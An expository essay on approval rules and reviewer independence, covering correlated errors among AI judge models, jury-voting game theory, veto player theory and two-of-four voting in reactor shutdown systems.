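Developers now use AI models to check other models' work, and often choose a checker from a different company in the hope that it will make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. For multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer. The rate was 60% on a public leaderboard with 71 models, where choosing wrong answers at random would have given 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models,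 it was 42%, against 13% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

These percentages leave out how often both models err, so they are not values of r. Later studies measured r. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how one sentence relates to another, and used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which a standard formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), converts into about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Questions that are hard for everyone explained only 7% of the panel's overall shortfall in accuracy.

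Better models still share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had three models from competing companies, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On safety comparisons, they were right only 71% of the time and the correlation was 0.60.

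People also share errors, but possibly less often than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models that forecast 568 events, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human figures come from other research, so the comparison is rough. A surprising event also makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation for both people and models.

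With three or more reviewers, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all of them err at once. If three reviewers each err on half of all proposals and no two of them are correlated, all three may err together on a quarter of the proposals, or never. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved that this problem is general and measured it with 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics questions, so no method of choosing among their answers, including voting, could have got those questions right. That is about twice the 2.3% that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations, though the exact ratio is uncertain because the 5.2% represents only 17 questions.

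### Reducing the dependence

The most direct way to reduce shared errors is to give reviewers separate evidence. At Minot, an out-of-date schedule misled the weapon handlers, and it would also have misled a second person who read it. Knight and Leveson describe a project in which two sets of requirements were prepared independently and compared mathematically before anyone wrote the program. The comparison exposed errors in the requirements. In another project, one person wrote all the sets of requirements, using three specification languages, so they differed only in form. The case for separate evidence is strong in principle, but none of the experiments on programs, nurses or AI models varied the evidence while keeping the reviewers the same, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

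The evidence for blind first judgements, in which each reviewer decides before seeing the other's conclusion, is a little better. In the 2026 nursing trial, blind checks by pairs caught 11 percentage points more errors than checks by one nurse. But the trial had no group of primed pairs, so it does not separate the effect of blindness from the effect of adding a second person. The Sydney hospital's experience suggests that a written policy will not keep judgements blind when staff are busy. An approval system that hides the first answer until the second reviewer has entered one would probably work better.

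Using different methods has had mixed results. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' verdicts, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A second model that makes different mistakes may also make more of them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one AI judge of a different kind.

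Mixing strong and weak models worked better for Hossain and colleagues. The correlation between a frontier model's errors and a small open model's was only 0.07. Adding five small models to a panel of six frontier models made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent votes, up from 1.9. The accuracy of a majority vote rose from 67% to 71% on the safety comparisons. It rose from 90% to 91.5% on the general comparisons, but the three best models alone scored 93% on those. Weak reviewers have a further drawback under a rule that requires everyone to agree, because each of them can block good proposals.

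Reviewers who differ in background, employer or method may still make the same errors, so an organisation has to measure how often its reviewers fail together. It can mix proposals with known faults into their normal work and count how many get past everyone, much as the nursing trial planted errors in a simulation. Where nobody knows the right answers, Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking each reviewer separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If two reviewers accept both statements, they have certainly made an error together. Counting these cases gives a minimum rate of shared errors, because it misses every case in which both reviewers consistently believe the same false thing.

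## Why signatories may approve against their own judgment

The calculations so far assume that reviewers vote as their own reviews suggest. But a signatory who wants only the right decision may have a reason to vote otherwise. Suppose twelve people must all approve a proposal, and one of them has reviewed it and is mildly doubtful. Her vote changes the outcome only if the other eleven approve, and in that case eleven people have apparently found the proposal sound. She may decide that her doubt is probably a mistake, and sign.

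A vote is pivotal if it changes the outcome, given how everyone else has voted. Under majority rule, this happens when the others are evenly split, which is little evidence of who is right. Under unanimity, it happens only when everyone else has voted yes, which is some evidence that yes is right. The political economist Timothy Feddersen, in Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2007), describes a voter who reasons this way as delegating the decision to the group. She would do the same in a secret ballot, because she is not responding to pressure. But the other eleven jurors may be delegating too, in which case their votes are weaker evidence.

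### The jury model in approval terms

Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer worked out the consequences in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), an article about juries that must be unanimous to convict. Their model applies directly to approvals. A proposal is equally likely to be good or bad. Each of n signatories gets a private, independent signal about it that is right with probability p. They all want to approve if the probability that the proposal is good is above the same threshold, q. A threshold of 0.7 means that a false approval is 7/3 times as bad as a false rejection. The signatories vote without talking to each other, and the proposal passes only if everyone approves.

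Suppose everyone votes honestly. A signatory with a bad signal knows that her vote matters only if the other n − 1 signals are good. Her bad signal cancels one of them, so the odds that the proposal is good are (p/(1 − p))^(n − 2). If p is 0.8 and there are three signatories, the odds are 4 to 1, or 80%. If the threshold for approval is 70%, she should approve despite her bad signal, so honest voting is not stable.

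If every doubter always approved, though, approvals would carry no information, and each doubter would do better to trust her own signal and refuse. The equilibrium is in between. Each doubter approves with a probability s that leaves all of them indifferent between approving and refusing. A signatory then approves a good proposal with probability g = p + (1 − p)s and a bad one with probability b = (1 − p) + ps, and s is the solution to

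((1 − p)/p) · (g/b)^(n − 1) = q/(1 − q).

In a model where every signatory must approve, suppose each one's private judgment is right 80% of the time (p = 0.8) and each wants to be at least 70% sure that approval is correct before giving it (q = 0.7). A signatory who privately doubts the decision then approves 8% of the time if there are three signatories, and 71% of the time if there are twelve.

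It may seem odd for a careful official to choose at random, and voters do not do so in the model from *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries* (Duggan and Martinelli, 1998). The paper replaces the two signals with a continuous scale from strong evidence against to strong evidence in favour. Each voter sets a bar and approves if the evidence clears it. Under unanimity, voters set a lower bar than they would if deciding alone.

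### Three signatories and twelve

The table gives the results for p = 0.8, q = 0.7 and even prior odds. Under majority rule, honest voting is an equilibrium in both groups, so those rows need no adjustment.

| Signatories | Rule | Bad proposals approved | Good proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | All must approve, honest votes | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| 3 | All must approve, equilibrium | 1.9% | 45.5% |
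| 3 | Two must approve | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| 12 | All must approve, honest votes | Almost none | 93.1% |
| 12 | All must approve, equilibrium | 4.3% | 51.0% |
| 12 | Seven must approve | 0.4% | 1.9% |

With three signatories, unanimity protects much better against false approvals than majority rule does, even though doubters sometimes give way. With twelve, unanimity approves about eleven times as many bad proposals as majority rule and also rejects far more good ones. Adding even a fourth signatory makes unanimity less accurate, raising false approvals from 1.9% to 2.7% and false rejections from 45.5% to 47.5%.

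As the number of signatories grows, the share of bad proposals approved does not fall to zero. It approaches

[(1 − q)(1 − p) / (qp)]^(p/(2p − 1)),

which is 5.1% here, while false rejections approach 52.5%. Duggan and Martinelli proved that the problem does not depend on having only two possible signals. In their model, the chance of a mistake goes to zero as the group grows under every rule that requires a fixed share of the votes, except unanimity. In one of their examples, the error rates under unanimity stay the same however many people vote.

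The doubters in this model have a good reason to approve. If all twelve voters voted honestly, they would reject 93% of good proposals. If doubters approve most of the time, the figure falls to 51%, which is worth the extra false approvals at a threshold of 70%. But the signatures then become much less informative, and anyone who reads them as twelve separate endorsements will be badly misled. Twelve honest approvals would multiply the odds that a proposal is good by nearly 17 million, whereas twelve equilibrium approvals multiply them by about 11, less than the 16 that two honest approvals would provide.

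The result depends heavily on the threshold. With p at 0.8 and even prior odds, three signatories can vote honestly under unanimity if a false approval is at least 4 times as bad as a false rejection. Each further signatory multiplies the required ratio by 4, so five signatories require a ratio of 64 and twelve require about a million. Unanimity is the best voting rule in Sah and Stiglitz's model under the same conditions. Doubters are therefore tempted to give way when the organisation has asked for more signatures than the stakes justify. For a missile launch or a comparably dangerous decision, a few signatories who understand the stakes do not have this reason to suppress a doubt.

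### Two signatories

A two-key rule is the simplest case. If one signatory has a good signal and the other a bad one, and both signals are equally reliable, they cancel out. Assuming the other signatory approved honestly, the doubter should return to the confidence they both had before either looked at the proposal. If that confidence is below the threshold for approval, she should refuse. Honest voting is then stable, provided that two good signals are enough to justify approval. With even prior odds and a threshold of 70%, two signatories approve 4% of bad proposals, as multiplying their individual error rates predicts.

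If prior confidence is above the threshold, signatories no longer always vote honestly. Suppose that 80% of proposals are good and the threshold is still 70%. A signatory deciding alone would refuse after a bad signal, because it would reduce her confidence to 50%. When a second signatory must also approve, in equilibrium each approves one time in five after a bad signal. Together they then approve 13% of bad proposals, compared with 4% if both voted honestly.

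At a prior of 90%, a bad signal reduces a lone signatory's confidence to 69%, just under the threshold, so she would still refuse. She would approve 20% of bad proposals. In the equilibrium where two signatories behave alike, each approves 94% of the time after a bad signal, and the pair approves 91% of bad proposals. In another equilibrium, one always signs and the other decides alone, which gives the same result as having one signatory.

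Approval is the expected result in most organisations. Staff usually drop or repair the weakest proposals before anyone has to sign, so a signatory can reasonably start out confident. Whether that confidence does harm depends on the stakes. Suppose 99% of proposals are good. If a false approval is 1,000 times as bad as a false rejection, a signatory should approve only when she is about 99.9% sure the proposal is good, so if she has doubts she should still refuse. If a false approval is only 20 times as bad, the threshold is about 95%, and she has a reason to approve despite her doubts. Signatories may also apply a lower threshold than the organisation's, even when the organisation's is right, perhaps because refusing would be worse for them than sharing in a mistake.

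The argument also assumes that the two signatories' errors are independent. The more correlated the errors are, the less weight a doubting signatory should give to the other's approval, and one who overlooks this will defer too readily.

### Sending a proposal back, and talking first

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 2000) adds two features of real juries that the jury model leaves out, one at a time, and finds that each makes honest voting an equilibrium under fairly general conditions. Unanimity then avoids wrong verdicts better than any other rule, which reverses the original result.

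The possibility of a mistrial gives jurors less reason to vote against their own judgment. Where a jury must be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict, a split jury leads to a mistrial and possibly a new trial. A doubtful juror who holds out against eleven others does not free the defendant, so she does less harm if she is wrong. Her vote can also be pivotal when the other eleven want to acquit, and then a vote to convict would prevent a correct acquittal. An approval process can work the same way by sending a disputed proposal back for more work and rejecting it only if the signatories agree. A signatory who knows that her refusal will lead to another test has less reason to approve despite her doubts than one who thinks it will end the project.

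Coughlan's model lets jurors communicate before they vote, through a non-binding straw poll whose totals they all see. If they share the same threshold for conviction, they have no reason to mislead each other, and the poll gives everyone the same evidence. A juror then no longer has to infer what the others know from the fact that her vote might be decisive. Feddersen makes this point to Kellogg Insight, where he describes the original model as "not a claim about how people actually reason".

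But signatories often have different thresholds, and then they may not report their evidence honestly in a straw poll. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005), in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, give an example with three jurors, which works equally well with signatories. Two cautious signatories will approve only if all three have favourable evidence. The third is keener and will approve if at least one of the three has it. Suppose the keen one has unfavourable evidence. Under unanimity, her report in the straw poll matters only if both of the others have favourable evidence, because otherwise they will refuse whatever she says. Two favourable pieces of evidence are enough for her, so she does better to claim that hers is favourable too. Lying is also safe, because if the poll shows that the others both have unfavourable evidence, she can veto the proposal in the real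 vote.

Majority rule removes that safety. If she does not know how cautious the others are, her lie might convince two keen colleagues with unfavourable evidence to approve a proposal that none of the three would want, and they could outvote her. This risk may be enough to keep her honest, depending on the probabilities. In the example, if the evidence is right 80% of the time, everyone reports honestly when the chance that any other member is cautious is between about 36% and 64%. The range widens as the evidence becomes more accurate.

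Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove more generally that, under unanimity, full honesty in the discussion is possible only if the members know that they would always agree once they had the same evidence. Uncertainty about each other's leanings encourages candor under majority rule, but not under unanimity. Asking members of a majority-rule committee to declare their leanings before the discussion can therefore make them less candid.

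This is a serious objection to relying on discussion alone, but it applies to claims that nobody can check. If the keen signatory's evidence is a test report and approval must be unanimous, any cautious colleague can refuse to sign until she produces it. The problem is more likely with evidence that is hard to document, such as an engineer's impression that a team rushed its testing. The theorem also concerns complete honesty, and a discussion can be useful even if the signatories are not completely honest.

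### Separating a doubt from a veto

Under plain unanimity, a signatory cannot vote to report unfavourable evidence without also blocking the proposal. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, argue for majority rule with veto power. Members can vote for a proposal, vote against it, or veto it, and it passes if a majority supports it and nobody vetoes it. Any member can still block a proposal, but can also express doubt without vetoing it. They show that this rule is Pareto superior to the usual unanimous rules, meaning that it makes some members better off and none worse off.

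In the example with twelve signatories, a doubter would vote against the proposal but not veto it, because seven approvals outweigh her one bad signal. The group would get the same results as under majority rule, approving 0.4% of bad proposals and rejecting 1.9% of good ones, compared with 4.3% and 51% under unanimity. If the stakes were higher, doubters would use the veto more. Three signatories with a threshold of 90% would each veto after a bad signal, because two approvals and one doubt make the proposal only 80% likely to be good. The rule would then give the same results as honest unanimity.

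Laboratory results support the theory. In *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016) found that majority rule with a veto did better than unanimity, and that strategic voting described participants' behaviour fairly well. An organisation would still have to make sure people feel free to use the veto. A nervous signatory could easily choose an option milder than the veto to avoid a confrontation that the situation calls for.

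### What people do in experiments

Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the jury model in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). Participants in groups of three or six had to decide which of two jars the experimenters had chosen. Each privately saw one ball, whose colour pointed to the right jar 70% of the time. Some groups decided by majority. In others, choosing one particular jar required a unanimous vote, and any other result counted as a decision for the other jar. Some groups held a straw poll before voting.

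Under unanimity without a straw poll, participants whose ball favoured the default often voted against it. They did so 36% of the time in groups of three and 48% of the time in groups of six. The model predicts 31% and 65%, a larger increase with group size than was observed.

The model was less accurate for whole groups. For groups of six, it predicts the equivalent of a false approval 19% of the time under unanimity and 7% under majority rule, but in the experiment unanimity led to fewer false approvals than majority rule. One reason is that a false approval under unanimity requires every doubter to give way, so the rate drops sharply if doubters give way somewhat less often than the model predicts. If doubters in a group of six give way 48% of the time instead of 65%, false approvals fall from 19% to about 7%. A few stubborn people who always vote their own signal would reduce false approvals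 further.

Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity in groups of nine, with and without free discussion. They also varied whether members had common or conflicting interests. In theory, discussion could prevent many mistakes. If each of nine people has a signal that is right 70% of the time, and false approvals and false rejections are equally bad, strategic voting under unanimity without discussion should produce a false approval rate of 20% and a false rejection rate of 48%. Pooling their signals would reduce both rates to 10%.

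Without discussion, the three rules led to significantly different outcomes, in the directions predicted by the theory. With discussion, the differences shrank and decisions improved under every rule. Participants mostly sent their messages to the whole group and told the truth about their signals, even though some had conflicting interests. This was more candour than purely strategic behaviour would imply. But these were short computer sessions about coloured balls, with no careers or product launches at stake.

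### Signatories who talk

Pivotal reasoning probably causes few false approvals when a small group of signatories meets, looks at the evidence together and broadly agrees on how much risk is acceptable. The experiments suggest that talking removes most of the effect, and high stakes weaken the reason for it. False approvals are more of a concern when eight or ten people approve separately through an electronic form, see only that others have signed, and expect nearly every proposal to pass. These conditions are close to the silent voting in the model. Even without pivotal reasoning, a busy person may approve because they assume somebody else would have noticed a problem.

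Discussion has its own drawback, because it can turn independent checks into primed ones, like most of those at the Sydney hospital. Signatories can avoid much of this priming by recording their findings separately before they share them and vote. A signatory may still approve a proposal she had doubts about, sometimes rightly, but the others will know about her doubts when they decide.

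## Why more veto players make change harder

The reviewers in the calculations so far mostly wanted the same thing and differed in their evidence or caution. But a signatory may also refuse a proposal she fully understands because she does not want it. Tsebelis's theory of veto players describes which changes are still possible when people with different aims must all agree.

### The winset

Each veto player has an ideal point, which is the outcome it would choose if it decided alone. The status quo is the outcome now in force. A player prefers whichever of two outcomes is closer to its ideal point. The winset is the set of outcomes that every veto player prefers to the status quo, and if it is empty, the status quo stays in place.

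Suppose two parties govern together and must both agree to change the legal minimum of paid holiday, which is now 10 days a year. Party A wants 20 days. It prefers anything between 10 and 30 to the present minimum, because 30 is as far from 20 as 10 is. Party B wants 26 days and prefers anything between 10 and 42. The winset, which is the range of changes both parties prefer to the present minimum, runs from 10 to 30.

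Now a third party joins the government. If it wants 14 days, it will accept only increases to less than 18, so the winset shrinks to between 10 and 18. If it wants 8 days, it would rather cut the minimum, so the winset is empty. If it wants 23 days, it will accept any increase up to 36, so the winset still runs from 10 to 30. A new veto player can never enlarge the winset, because it can only reject outcomes that the others would have accepted.

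Veto players can't agree to change a status quo that lies between their ideal points, so the further apart those points are, the more policies are locked in. If one party wants a minimum of 20 days and the other wants 26, any existing minimum from 20 to 26 days will stay in place, since every change would make one of them worse off. If the first party wants 14 days instead, the range widens to 14 to 26.

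The party that wanted 23 days made no difference because its ideal point lay between those of the other two. Tsebelis calls this absorption. If both outer parties prefer a new minimum to the old one, their ideal points are both on the new minimum's side of the halfway mark between the two minimums. Any ideal point between theirs is on that side too, so a party in the middle never has a reason to object. The same holds when players decide several issues at once, if "between" means inside the area that the others' ideal points enclose.

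A veto player can also be a group, and a group that needs a large majority is easier to satisfy when its members want similar things. Suppose a five-member council must approve the new minimum by at least four votes. If its members want 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28 days, four of them will accept an increase only if it stays below 22. If they want 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 days, the limit rises to 28.

Under simple majority rule, cohesion has the opposite effect, but only when several issues are decided together. On a single issue, the middle member decides, so both councils would accept anything below 30. On several issues, a divided group can accept more changes than a cohesive one, because different majorities can form behind different packages. Any outcome that a majority prefers to the status quo lies within d + 2r of the group's centre, where d is the distance from the centre to the status quo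 and r measures how far the group is from having a single middle position (zero for one person).

Absences can raise the required majority without anyone changing the rule. If a proposal needs votes from more than half of all members and a quarter are away, about two-thirds of those present must vote for it. The European Parliament had this problem, and its leaders responded by concentrating votes on Wednesdays. An approval form that treats silence as refusal has the same effect.

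Who makes the proposal largely determines which outcome in the winset the players choose. If A can make B a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the result is 20 days, and if B makes the offer, it is 26. With a third party that wants 14, the result would be 14 if that party proposed and just under 18 if A or B did. Who makes the proposal matters less when the winset is smaller.

### Counting signatories by what they want

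Suppose three managers must agree on how long to test a product before selling it. The sales director wants three months, the chief executive six and the head of safety twelve. The chief executive's preference rules out no further changes, because any change that satisfies the other two also satisfies the chief executive. If the company replaces the head of safety with a second sales director who also wants three months, it still needs three signatures, but nobody will insist on a test longer than six months. James Madison similarly argued that two legislative chambers make "sinister combinations" less likely the more they differ. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, cites this as an early form of his own idea.

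A signatory whose aims add no further check may still catch errors. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, the two reviewers want the same thing, and the second still stops bad proposals that the first lets through. An organisation that wants a check on both aims and errors may have to accept less candour, because signatories with different aims have more reason to misreport their evidence.

We can also easily misjudge whether two people want the same thing. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, gives an example from German tax law. Politicians and judges both believed in taxing different kinds of income equally. But the politicians also had to consider budgets, elections and efficiency, and they almost always favoured unequal taxes. The judges of the Constitutional Court had to choose a position they could defend in law, and the court became a crucial veto player. Two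 managers who both want a safe product may similarly disagree if one also has a sales target.

### How much consent to require

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, asked how many people's consent a group should require. They imagined someone weighing two costs to choose a rule before any particular decision comes up.

A member of a group expects some harm from decisions that others make without her consent. That expected harm is highest if any one member can act for the whole group. If any resident of a town could order repairs to their own street at the taxpayers' expense, for example, everyone would order too many. The expected harm falls as the group's rule requires more members to agree, and it reaches zero when everyone must agree, because she can then veto anything that would hurt her.

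The second is the cost of reaching agreement, which rises with each additional consent and very steeply near unanimity. When 80 of 100 people must agree, the others can replace anyone who asks for too much. But nobody can be replaced if all 100 must agree, so each person can demand most of the gain in return for consenting.

The best rule minimizes the sum of two things: the harm people expect from decisions made without their consent, and the effort of reaching agreement. For most decisions, that rule requires less than unanimity. When a decision could severely harm someone, as when a government changes property rights, the expected harm stays high until almost everyone must agree, so a rule close to unanimity is worth the extra effort.

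Agreement can be much easier to reach when it doesn't have to be unanimous, even if the threshold is only slightly lower. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the same book, Buchanan and Tullock describe towns where a fifth of the nearby property owners can block an exception to the zoning rules, so a developer needs the consent of about 80% of them rather than all. They also show that it is easier to get agreement from any majority of a large group than from every member of a group the size of that majority. By this reasoning, an organisation that needs five signatures can reduce hold-outs by accepting them from any five of eight qualified people, provided it does not need a particular person's expertise or point of view.

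Buchanan and Tullock argue in *The Rule of Unanimity* that a rational person would always want unanimity if reaching agreement had no cost. But a veto protects her only from what the group decides, and she may also suffer from what continues when the group makes no decision. One of their examples is a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbours' laundry. If the owner can veto a limit on smoke, the laundry stays dirty unless the neighbours pay the owner to consent. Buchanan and Tullock do count the benefits lost when agreement fails as part of the cost of reaching agreement. When the status quo is dangerous, these lost benefits may be the largest cost.

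### Evidence from parliaments

In *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (1999), Tsebelis tested his theory on laws and decrees about working time and working conditions in fifteen western European countries from 1981 to 1991. As he expected, governments whose parties were further apart produced fewer significant laws. But the effect was small. Ganghof points out that the most divided governments passed, on average, only about one law fewer than single-party governments. Much of the result also comes from four exceptional governments, three of them unusually long-lived, and it is not statistically significant without them.

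A much larger test had mixed results. Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017), in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*, counted about 5,600 economic and social reforms in 13 countries over 20 years, drawing on more than 1,000 reports by country experts. They used election manifestos to measure the distance between governing parties. Across all governments, distance had no clear effect on the number of reforms. But in coalitions that would lose their majority if any party left, the predicted number of reforms fell from about 21 a year when the parties were closest to about 14 when they were furthest apart.

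The other governments were either coalitions that had more parties than they needed and could outvote one of them, or minority governments that needed votes from the opposition. Tsebelis treats all governing parties, and only those parties, as veto players, so he probably counts too many in the oversized coalitions and too few in the minority governments. The theory works best where each party really can block a law. In an organisation, too, the names on an approval form may be a poor guide to who can block a decision.

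Becher (2010), in *Constraining Ministerial Power*, studied labour-market reforms in 20 industrial democracies between 1973 and 2000 and found that a minister's party affected the reforms only when the veto players held fairly similar policy positions. But veto players only partly explain how much governments do. Angelova and colleagues also found about a quarter more reforms in years of recession.

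Ganghof's main objection is that researchers seldom know what veto players want. Experts can place a party on a scale from left to right, but that placement is a poor guide to the party's position on a particular law. Inferring what a party wanted from how it voted makes the explanation circular. Preferences can also change. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, left-wing governments in Australia and New Zealand made large cuts too, although they did not generally favour lower taxes for the rich. Ganghof attributes this to finance ministers changing their minds about what high rates would achieve. If so, veto players within a country may have changed their minds together, and their number would matter much less.

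Researchers also have a lot of freedom to decide who counts as a veto player. The political scientist David Mayhew found that the United States passes about as many important laws when different parties control the presidency and Congress as when one party controls both, which looks like evidence against the theory. Tsebelis replies that an important bill usually needs 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, so it needs support from both parties either way. His explanation is plausible, but he offered it after the result was known, and researchers who can choose the veto players this freely can make the theory fit almost any result.

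### Why players rarely use their vetoes

Governments in the European Union almost never vote against a proposal. König and Junge (2009), in *Why Don't Veto Players Use Their Power?*, examined 48 contested proposals on which experts had recorded each government's position. A model in which governments compare each proposal with the status quo predicted 176 "no" votes out of 720, but governments cast only 14. On the proposals that required unanimity, the model predicted 47 "no" votes and governments cast none.

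This is partly because the European Commission, which drafts the proposals, avoids those that would divide governments. Where König and Junge knew both a government's position and the status quo, 64% of positions favoured more European integration than the status quo and only 8% favoured less. People do not propose what they expect someone to block, so a veto can have a large effect without anyone using it, and an organisation can't tell whether a signatory matters by counting refusals.

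The other part is probably logrolling, in which one government supports a proposal it dislikes in return for support on another. Tsebelis's model rules out such trades. König and Junge simulated packages of proposals and found that linking just a few was enough to produce broad support. This shows that trades could explain the voting, but not that governments made them. Logrolling is often a reasonable way for governments to settle conflicts of interest, but it is much more worrying in safety decisions, because a manager who approves a colleague's risky project in return for approval of her own no longer acts as a check.

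Players may also reject more changes than Tsebelis's model predicts. An opposition party can lose votes by helping the government succeed, so it may reject a small improvement. Ganghof describes this with a "sacrifice ratio", the largest distance from its ideal point that a player will accept, divided by the distance from its ideal point to the status quo. In Tsebelis's model the ratio is 1, so if party A wants 20 days of holiday and the status quo is 10, it will accept anything from 10 to 30 days. With a ratio of 0.6, it will accept only 14 to 26.

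### When stability becomes gridlock

For a missile launch, the status quo is that the missile stays in its silo, and the two-key rule exists to make that hard to change. Stability can also be valuable in ordinary politics. Tsebelis cites research by Witold Henisz, who found higher investment and growth in countries whose governments cannot easily change the economic rules.

But vetoes protect bad policies as well as good ones. Robert Franzese found that countries with many veto players tended to keep their existing pattern of budget deficits. Italy, which had high debts, went on running large deficits, while Switzerland went on running small ones. A good status quo can also turn bad when circumstances change, as when the oil shocks of the 1970s disrupted economic growth. Veto players who were content with the old policy may then be unable to agree on a new one.

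People who can't get a decision through one body often turn to another. When President Mitterrand refused to sign decrees from a right-wing French government, the government passed the same measures through parliament as laws, which he could not veto. The European Court of Justice advanced integration through its judgments while European governments needed unanimity and decided little. It became less active after governments began using qualified majority voting. Tsebelis expects courts and officials generally to gain freedom when there are many veto players, because politicians cannot agree to overrule them. An approval rule that blocks too much may therefore shift decisions to people who were not chosen to make them.

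Tsebelis suggests using different rules for different kinds of decision. The United States requires the House, the Senate and the president to agree on ordinary laws, but leaves monetary policy to an independent agency that can act faster. Companies face a similar choice. If a company requires the same five signatures to release a product and to recall it, disagreement among the signatories keeps an unreleased product in the laboratory, but it also keeps a product on sale after it turns out to be dangerous.

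## Who may stop, who must agree, and what happens in a deadlock

A company can keep disagreement from blocking a recall by using different rules for starting and stopping an action. The proceed-by-all rule requires every signatory to agree before an action starts, while the halt-by-any rule lets any one authorised person stop it once it is under way.

Before an action starts, "all must agree" and "any one may stop it" are the same rule, as long as nothing happens by default. If three people must all approve a launch, any one of them can prevent it. If any one of them can prevent it, it goes ahead only when all three are willing.

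The two rules give different results if silence counts as consent. Suppose each of three managers is independently away or too busy to answer one time in ten. If silence counts as refusal, a proposal that all three would support fails 27% of the time. If silence counts as consent, that proposal always passes, but a proposal that one manager would have opposed also passes one time in ten. The default outcome is what happens if the decision-makers do not agree or do not answer.

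Once an action has started, the power to withhold approval is no longer enough to stop it, because continuing doesn't require anyone's decision. A signatory who approved a product in January and learns of a fault in March cannot stop its sale by withholding her signature. She needs either a power to halt the sale or an approval that expires. If everyone has to sign again each month, any signatory can end the sale by not signing.

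After a halt, someone must decide whether to restart. If the manager in charge can restart the work at once, the person who called the halt is only an adviser. If restarting requires that person's agreement, one mistaken or stubborn person can block the work for good. An organisation therefore needs a separate rule for restarting, chosen before anyone calls a halt.

### How shutdown systems vote

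Engineers face the same choice when they design systems that shut down a chemical plant or a reactor. Suppose each sensor misses a real danger with probability d and raises a false alarm with probability s, and that sensors fail independently. If either of two sensors can stop the plant, the system misses a danger only when both sensors miss it, with probability d². But either sensor can also cause a false stop, so that probability roughly doubles, to 2s. If both sensors must agree to stop the plant, the probability of a missed danger is about 2d and that of a false stop is s². If two of three sensors must agree, any of three pairs can cause either kind of failure, so the probabilities are about 3d² and 3s².

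| Votes needed to stop | Missed dangers | False stops | If d = 1% | If s = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | d | s | 1% | 2% |
| Either of two | d² | 2s | 0.01% | 4% |
| Both of two | 2d | s² | 2% | 0.04% |
| Two of three | 3d² | 3s² | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| Two of four | 4d³ | 6s² | 0.0004% | 0.24% |

Stopping when two of three sensors detect danger leads to far fewer missed dangers and false stops than relying on a single sensor. Stopping when either of two sensors detects danger misses even fewer dangers but causes many more false stops. If a real danger is present on one occasion in a hundred, the either-of-two rule is better than two of three only when a missed danger is more than about 19,000 times as harmful as a false stop.

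These systems are committees of the kind that Sah and Stiglitz studied, except that the votes are to keep running rather than to approve. According to Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, a system that needs k of n votes to stop needs n − k + 1 votes to keep running. A system that either of two votes can stop therefore needs both to keep running, which is a two-key rule, and one that stops on two votes of four needs three to keep running.

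Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018), a guide from an engineering consultancy, gives the example of a sensor that fails to respond to 3.3% of dangers. If there are two such sensors and either can trigger a stop, the system misses only 0.14% of dangers but has twice as many false stops as with one sensor. If both must agree, it misses 6.6% of dangers, but false stops are about 1,500 times rarer than with one sensor. If two of three must agree, it misses 0.43%, and false stops are about 500 times rarer. The 0.14% is slightly higher than 3.3% squared (0.11%), probably because a broken sensor can go unnoticed until someone tests it, so both sensors are most likely to be broken just before a test.

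Kenexis appears to leave out failures with a shared cause. Lundteigen and Rausand add a term for them, which becomes the largest term even when such failures are a small share of the total. If 5% of a sensor's false alarms came from something that affected all three sensors at once, requiring two of the three to agree would lead to about 27 times as many false stops as Kenexis calculates, but still only about one-nineteenth as many as a single sensor would cause.

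False stops can also be dangerous. Shutting down and restarting put stress on equipment, accidents can happen during start-up, and operators who have seen many false alarms may stop trusting the system. An international standard for the process industries requires engineers to specify an acceptable rate of false stops, but Ye (2020) observes in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* that engineers are often preoccupied with missed dangers and unfamiliar with the false-stop rate.

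### Two votes out of four in a reactor

The *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a training manual from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes how two-of-four voting works in a common type of reactor. Four separately powered channels measure the pressure of the cooling water. If any two read above 2,385 pounds per square inch, the system cuts the power that holds up the control rods, and the rods fall into the core and stop the reaction. Two independent sets of circuits count the votes, and either can drop the rods. An operator can also drop them with either of two manual switches.

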